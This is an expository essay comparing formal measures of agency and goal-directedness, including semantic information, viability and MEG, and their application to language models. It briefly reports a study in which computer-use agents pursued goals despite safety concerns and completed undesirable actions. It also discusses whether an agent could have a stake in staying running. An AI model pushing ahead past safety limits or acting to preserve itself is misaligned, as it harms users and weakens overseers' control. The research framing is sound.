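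*Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* nevertheless argues that such actions don't depend on a particular observer. Everything outside the entity is the same in both histories, so no observer elsewhere in the system could predict which of the two futures will follow. Other events, by contrast, may look like actions only because an observer knows too little. However, if even one distant cell always recorded the glider's stage, no two histories would have the same surroundings, and the glider would no longer count as acting. The paper also treats the set of entities as a largely independent choice, so actions are objective only once someone has chosen that set.

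### Agency relative to a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that such choices are unavoidable. They define agency by four conditions and claim that each requires a commitment the system itself doesn't supply. Together, these commitments form a frame of reference.

- An agent needs a boundary, but we can draw one in several sensible ways. A person using a stick could include the stick or not, and a learning program could include its whole neural network or only the last few layers.
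- It must be the source of its own actions. Kenton and colleagues had developed a causal test for something close to this, and they acknowledged that its result depends on which variables the model contains.
- It must have goals. But a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C behaves as if its goal were 20°C, and a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour at all. Someone has to say which goals count as meaningful.
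- It must adapt. A fixed rule that links each input to an output adapts if any change in output counts, and doesn't if only a change in the rule counts.

The glider fits this account well. If the variables are cells, each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours, and no variable represents the glider, so it can't be identified as the source of anything. If the variables are the glider's position and shape, its current shape determines its next shape as long as the surrounding grid is empty.

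Abel and colleagues don't offer a formal proof, and their claims are weaker than their conclusion. For the source of action, they claim only that two plausible frames give different answers in some cases. Some systems, perhaps including birds, could still be agents in every plausible frame, and others in none. The paper also calls the choice of frame arbitrary, but it would not be arbitrary if a principle, such as preferring the frame that predicts best, could justify one choice over another, and the paper leaves that question open. Speed depends on a frame of reference too, but physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another. Nobody has a rule for converting agency, so two researchers who disagree about whether something is an agent may not be able to tell whether they disagree about the system or only about the frame.

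*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) takes the opposite view to Abel and colleagues, though it does not reply to them directly. It opposes accounts that attribute agency from outside, because their verdict may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes. It looks instead for laws that hold for the agent as a whole and are independent of the laws that govern its parts, so that the agent itself can initiate an action. A glider would probably fail this test, because its movement follows entirely from the rule for single cells. If a system did have such laws, they would give an objective reason to describe it as a whole. It is difficult to show how a whole can have its own laws without violating those of physics, and the paper says earlier work had left this unclear.

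### Why one cannot search for the viability function

Researchers can report the result for every timescale instead of choosing one. The salmon's information could then be reported, without contradiction, as harmful to the individual's lifespan and necessary over generations. Researchers can take the starting distribution from observation if they want to know how a system fares in the conditions it actually meets. They can find a boundary by searching, as long as everyone agrees on the candidates and the score. These methods still require decisions, but researchers can make them once and apply them in the same way to rocks, gliders and birds.

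Viability is different, because searching for the function that gives the most semantic information makes the measure useless. Suppose dark stones lie in shady fields and pale stones in sunny ones, so they all stay lukewarm. Swapping them between fields would make some hot and others cold. If we define a stone's viability as its probability of having a mild temperature, the stones have valuable information about their fields. The same function seemed reasonable for an animal that regulates its body temperature.

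One can do this whenever scrambling changes how often the system ends up in any of its states. Let $p$ be the actual distribution of states at time $\tau$ and $\hat p$ the distribution after scrambling. Then declare that the system exists only in the states that scrambling made rarer. This choice gives the largest possible loss of viability for any set $K$ of viable states:

$$\max_{K}\left[p(X_\tau\in K) - \hat p(X_\tau\in K)\right] = \tfrac12\sum_x |p(x)-\hat p(x)|$$

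The right-hand side measures how much scrambling changes the system's future, whether for better or worse. It no longer depends on viability, so any consequence for the system counts as meaningful. To avoid this, someone has to define survival before looking at the effects of scrambling.

Using negative entropy as the measure of viability is such a decision, and it has the advantage of being the same for every system. But it fails for gliders, as it did for the frozen bacteria. Some collisions between gliders leave only empty cells, which have an entropy of 0, so a destroyed glider has a higher viability than one still cycling through its four shapes. The probability that the pattern is still a glider would be a better measure, but it requires a list of the changes a glider can survive. The rules of the Game of Life don't determine whether a glider that leaves a collision in a new direction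 is the same one that entered it.

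## What these measures add to utility-based measures of goal-directedness, and what they miss

Researchers who have to define survival before they can measure viability could instead define a goal and test how well it predicts a system's behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in treating a system as having goals whenever this helps us predict what it does. On this view, agency involves a utility function as part of an observer's explanation, so it is no objection that the observer supplied it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert, however, wanted information that has meaning for the system itself.

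### Predicting choices from a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It is the improvement in an observer's predictions when the observer assumes that a system pursues a given utility function instead of acting at random. For a single decision, the calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a utility function $U(a,y)$ for action $a$ in state $y$.
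2. For every average utility that the system could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. Taking the most random one avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it does.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts the system's actual choices.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a random guess.

The policies in step 2 all have the same form, and only the number $\beta$, which sets how reliably the system takes the better action, differs between them. With $k$ possible actions,

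$$\pi_\beta(a|y) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a,y)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(a',y)}}, \qquad \text{MEG}_U = \max_\beta\, E\left[\log_2 \pi_\beta(A|Y)\right] + \log_2 k$$

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and then moves left or right. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is a policy that does the same. The average logarithm of the probability this policy gives to the mouse's choices is -0.72, compared with -1 for a coin flip, so MEG is 0.28 bits. MEG is 1 bit for a mouse that always goes to the cheese and 0 for one that goes there half the time. Doubling the utility does not change MEG, because $\beta$ halves. MEG is also 0 for any utility that the system's actions cannot affect.

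This is nearly the policy that gives relevant information, except that it omits the agent's habits $p(a)$. Relevant information and MEG are equal for the mouse, since it goes left as often as right, but they differ when one action is always best. An animal whose food always lies to the north has a relevant information of 0, but if it can move in four directions and always goes north, its MEG is 2 bits per move.

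MEG also doesn't measure whether a system succeeds. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 1 bit too, because the utility function predicts its choices equally well with a negative $\beta$. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such scores a minus sign, but they leave the sign out for simplicity.

### Rules, goals and changed consequences

Random action is a weak rival to a goal, since a system can be predictable simply because it follows a rule. In *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), the rival is a set of mechanical rules. An object moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. One explanation is an agent that mostly takes the best move towards one of the balloons. The other is a device that picks each move from a table, using only its last move and what is in front of it. If $M_g$ and $M_d$ are the probabilities that the agents and the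 devices give to the observed moves, and both explanations start with even odds, then

$$P(\text{agent}\,|\,\text{moves}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

Orseau and colleagues put the odds at roughly 940 to 1 that an object that went straight to a balloon was an agent. An object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was still classed as an agent, because simple rules could not easily produce its route. Objects that ran in circles or turned whenever they met a wall were classed as devices, although the second could be described as wanting to avoid walls. An object that made 100 random moves had a 92% probability of being a device, but neither explanation predicted its moves well. They call these probabilities subjective because they depend on which goals and rules the observer considers.

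In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this comparison covers only what a system actually does, so it could classify a rock as an agent if the rock were the right size to block a pipe. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. If the cheese is usually on the right and a researcher moves it to the left, a mouse that can learn this will change direction, but the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A thermostat fails the test because it would carry on as before if the heater began to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently for such a heater, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Likewise, a program trained by trial and error and then frozen fails alone but passes together with its training process. MacDermott and colleagues reply that the test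 depends on labelling some variables as mechanisms, and that the same mouse, modelled without those labels, no longer counts as an agent.

### A forager, a program and a clock

Three one-bit systems separate the utility-based measures from the information measures. At every step, food appears on the left or the right at random.

- The forager detects the food and goes to it. If it goes to the wrong side, it starves.
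- The program receives the same signal and makes the same choices by moving a marker on a screen. It keeps running whatever it chooses.
- The clock's pointer swings from one side to the other at every step, whatever the food does, and the clock keeps running.

The table gives the scores in bits per step. MEG uses a utility of 1 when the system picks the food's side and 0 otherwise. The semantic information is the observed kind, which is based on transfer entropy. Viability is the probability that the system is still alive or running.

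| System | MEG | Semantic information | Aut* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forager | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clock | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The forager and the program make identical choices, so MEG is the same for both. Scrambling distinguishes them, because a forager that can no longer detect the food goes to the wrong side half the time and starves, while the program carries on. Aut* is 0 for both, as it is for any system that copies a random bit. The clock picks the food's side half the time, no better than chance.

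These MEG scores hold only for this utility. If the utility is instead 1 whenever the pointer or the animal changes sides, the clock scores 1 bit and the other two score 0, because random food makes them change sides half the time. A MEG score therefore always describes a system and a goal together.

Comparing agents and devices gives the same ranking as MEG. Suppose the forager finds the food 100 times in a row, and each combination of food side and last move comes up 25 times. By the formulas in *Agents and Devices*, a food-seeking agent would make these moves with probability 1 in 101, and a device with probability about 1 in 457,000. The device's probability is the same for the clock's moves, but the food-seeking agent's is about 1 in $10^{31}$. The program again gets the same result as the forager, and the clock would count as an agent if alternating were added to the possible goals.

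The causal test doesn't separate the forager from the program either. Both follow fixed rules, so neither would adapt if the food became poisonous. But evolution would have produced a different forager in that case, and a programmer would have written a different program, so each passes the test if we include the process that made it. A clock also passes if we include its clockmaker, so the test is rather permissive when applied this way.

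### What the information measures add

The clearest advantage of these measures is that they don't require anyone to guess the system's goal. Someone still has to choose the viability function, but one choice, such as the probability of being alive, can serve for many organisms. When the goal is unknown, MEG requires searching a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system. If that class is broad enough and includes utility functions over the system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score, for much the same reason that any behaviour pursues some goal using the least information possible. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over the results of actions. They add that calculating how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would reveal little.

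Semantic information also captures what the system needs for itself, which is the only difference between the forager and the program. This helps with an objection that Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They ask whether the mouse's goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. In a maze with one piece of cheese, these goals all predict the same moves, so MEG is the same for each. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

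Scrambling gives part of an answer. We can give cream cheese to mice that would have found cheddar and see whether they live as long. If they do, the difference between the cheeses has no meaning for the mice in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's sense, just as the five-location agent needed only to know that food was within reach. But a mouse may consistently choose cheddar even though any cheese would keep it alive. Scrambling would miss this preference because it doesn't affect survival, whereas MEG could detect it if researchers offered the mouse both cheeses and used a utility function that favours cheddar.

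Some of the information measures also depend on how a system works inside, whereas MEG depends only on its choices. A recurrent network and its unrolled copy have the same MEG for every utility function, but they differ in $\Phi$. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that, because MEG relies on observed behaviour, two policies that differ only in their first move can have very different scores if that move leads them into different parts of their environment. They suggest that interventions might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour in one setting, and they hope to apply MEG to a network's internal states as well.

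### What they miss

The program in the table has an obvious goal, but the information measures do not detect it because, like the chess program, the program survives whether or not it succeeds. The measures can also miss a goal that does affect survival. The animal whose food always lies to the north has a semantic information of 0, however persistently it walks north, because there is no correlation to scramble.

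These measures also do not identify which goal a system pursues. A forager that needs 1 bit to find food and a prey animal that needs 1 bit to avoid a predator get the same score. The semantic content of their states would show that the forager's states depend on the food's location and the prey's on the predator's, but not which outcome either animal seeks, since an animal that sought out the predator could have states with the same content.

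MEG measures how goal-directed a system is toward a named goal, but it doesn't always identify the right goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect some outcome only through an earlier one, its MEG for the earlier outcome is at least as high. A mouse that can get cheese only by opening a box therefore scores at least as high for opening the box as for getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues can separate means from ends by cutting the link between them. Once opening the box no longer affects whether the mouse gets the cheese, a mouse that cares only about cheese stops adapting to changes in how the box opens.

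A search over utilities can also return a goal that is too narrow. In one experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, an agent crossed a grid beside a cliff, in a wind that often pushed it off course. They widened the goal from one square to four and calculated the best policy for each goal size. MEG for the true goal fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. MEG for the best-fitting utility stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so appeared to want only those.

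None of these measures distinguishes an agent's effort from its ability. Suppose a forager goes to the correct side 89% of the time. Its MEG is 0.5 bits, and so is its semantic information if every mistake shortens its life. The scores would be the same whether the forager had poor eyes or had good eyes and often didn't bother to look.

### Testing language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, built a measure around that distinction. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. If $R$ is the agent's average result, $R_0$ the result of acting at random, and $R_c$ the best result that its capabilities allow, then

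$$\text{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}$$

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, with an error of about 10% each time. To find $R_c$, Everitt and colleagues gave the model the easier task of estimating the height of one block, then used its errors to simulate 10,000 towers. Two blocks picked at random have an average total height of 15 centimetres. If a model measures well enough to average 17 centimetres but actually averages 16.5, its goal-directedness is 0.75.

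They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. The other tasks were to divide blocks into two towers of equal height, to build those towers despite random disruptions, and to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, though both seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that required measuring. All the models measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but took only one.

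The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in mostly the same order for how often they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This is fair evidence that the measure captures a lasting trait. A prompt telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. The result rests on the assumption that small tasks need less motivation than large ones. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt, as Everitt and colleagues stress. A model that its developers had trained to keep answers short might score lower because it was pursuing that goal instead.

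Other models seem to pursue their goals too hard. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested computer-use agents, which are language models that operate a computer through its screen, and found that they put the goal ahead of feasibility, safety or reliability in 80.8% of cases on average. GPT-4.1 did so in 84.4% of cases but completed the undesirable action in only 54.1%. These findings are compatible with Everitt and colleagues' result, because a model can neglect the careful work a goal requires and still disregard reasons to stop.

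Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked inside a model for the reasons behind its mistakes. GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in a fully visible grid. It chose a best move 97.3% of the time in grids 7 cells wide and 78.7% in grids 15 cells wide. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference. But when the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

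They then trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. In grids 11 cells wide, the network identified 75.7% of the cells correctly and usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the failures came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

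That inference is plausible, but the percentage needs a baseline. In an open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so a wrong move would count as good even on an unrelated map in up to about half of cases. Overall, the model's moves agreed slightly less with the reconstructed grid than with the real one. Altering the model's internal activity to shift the represented position of the model or the goal affected its choices only when the change was made in all layers at once, so it is uncertain whether the model uses the map that the network found.

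Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, give stronger causal evidence for a goal inside a model. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model, lists of two to four small programming tasks. They found 122 attention heads (components that bring information from earlier text into the present step) whose output encoded the next task. A description generated from that output matched the task about 60% of the time at the end of the previous line of code, and over 90% of the time by the indentation that opened the new line. When they moved the output into a half-written program in another language, the model usually did the same task there with different code.

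Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly reads this goal from the prompt, compares it with the code written so far and works on whatever remains. It doesn't seem to store the goal as it writes. Halfway through a task, changing what the heads read from the prompt could make the model switch to another task. The encoding is redundant, since blocking the 122 heads from attending to the prompt hardly affected the model's success, while blocking 250 heads reduced it sharply.

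### Does a language model have anything to lose?

All these tests start from a goal that a person wrote. Whether semantic information could apply to language models depends on whether they have any viability of their own.

The best argument against this is that a language model resembles the program in the table. Suppose someone scrambles a conversation, so that the model answers questions nobody asked. Its answers become useless, but the model's file is unchanged and the program that runs it works as before. The information in the conversation therefore has no viability value, and it has meaning only for the user. Sen Sharma and colleagues' account fits this view well. If the model takes its goal from the prompt each time, the goal disappears with the prompt, and the model is unharmed. It is even unclear what would count as the model's death, because deleting one copy leaves the others intact.

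The best case in favour considers a longer timescale and a larger system. A company keeps a model running because people use it. If the model lost its information about what users were asking, they would leave within weeks and the company would withdraw it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow the environment to help keep a system alive, as when a wearable device supplies a person's insulin. Domestic wheat is alive even though it would hardly survive without farmers. Training similarly preserves tendencies that earn rewards and removes others, and Kenton and colleagues count a training process as part of the agent.

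The second argument would count every useful tool as having semantic information. People throw away a barometer that is stuck, so by the same reasoning its information about the weather is semantic, and the program in the table would score 1 bit instead of 0. The measure would then no longer separate the forager from the program. But the first argument applies only to a model in an ordinary conversation. Someone could build an agent from the same model that has to pay for its own computing time and stops for good when its money runs out, which would put it in the forager's position. Its need for information would come from its designer, but so did the simulated forager's. A model's semantic information therefore depends on the arrangement in which it runs, and can be 0 in one arrangement and more than 0 in another.

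An experiment with such an agent could also show how the two kinds of measure complement each other. Scrambling the agent's readings of its bank balance would show how much it needs them to keep running. This would not establish that the agent is trying to keep running, because it might watch its balance only to finish its tasks. To test this, researchers could give it some tasks that it can finish only by spending the last of its money, and calculate MEG once with a utility for finishing the task and once with a utility for still running afterwards. An agent that spends the money would resemble the salmon, which needs information to stay alive but dies to reproduce.
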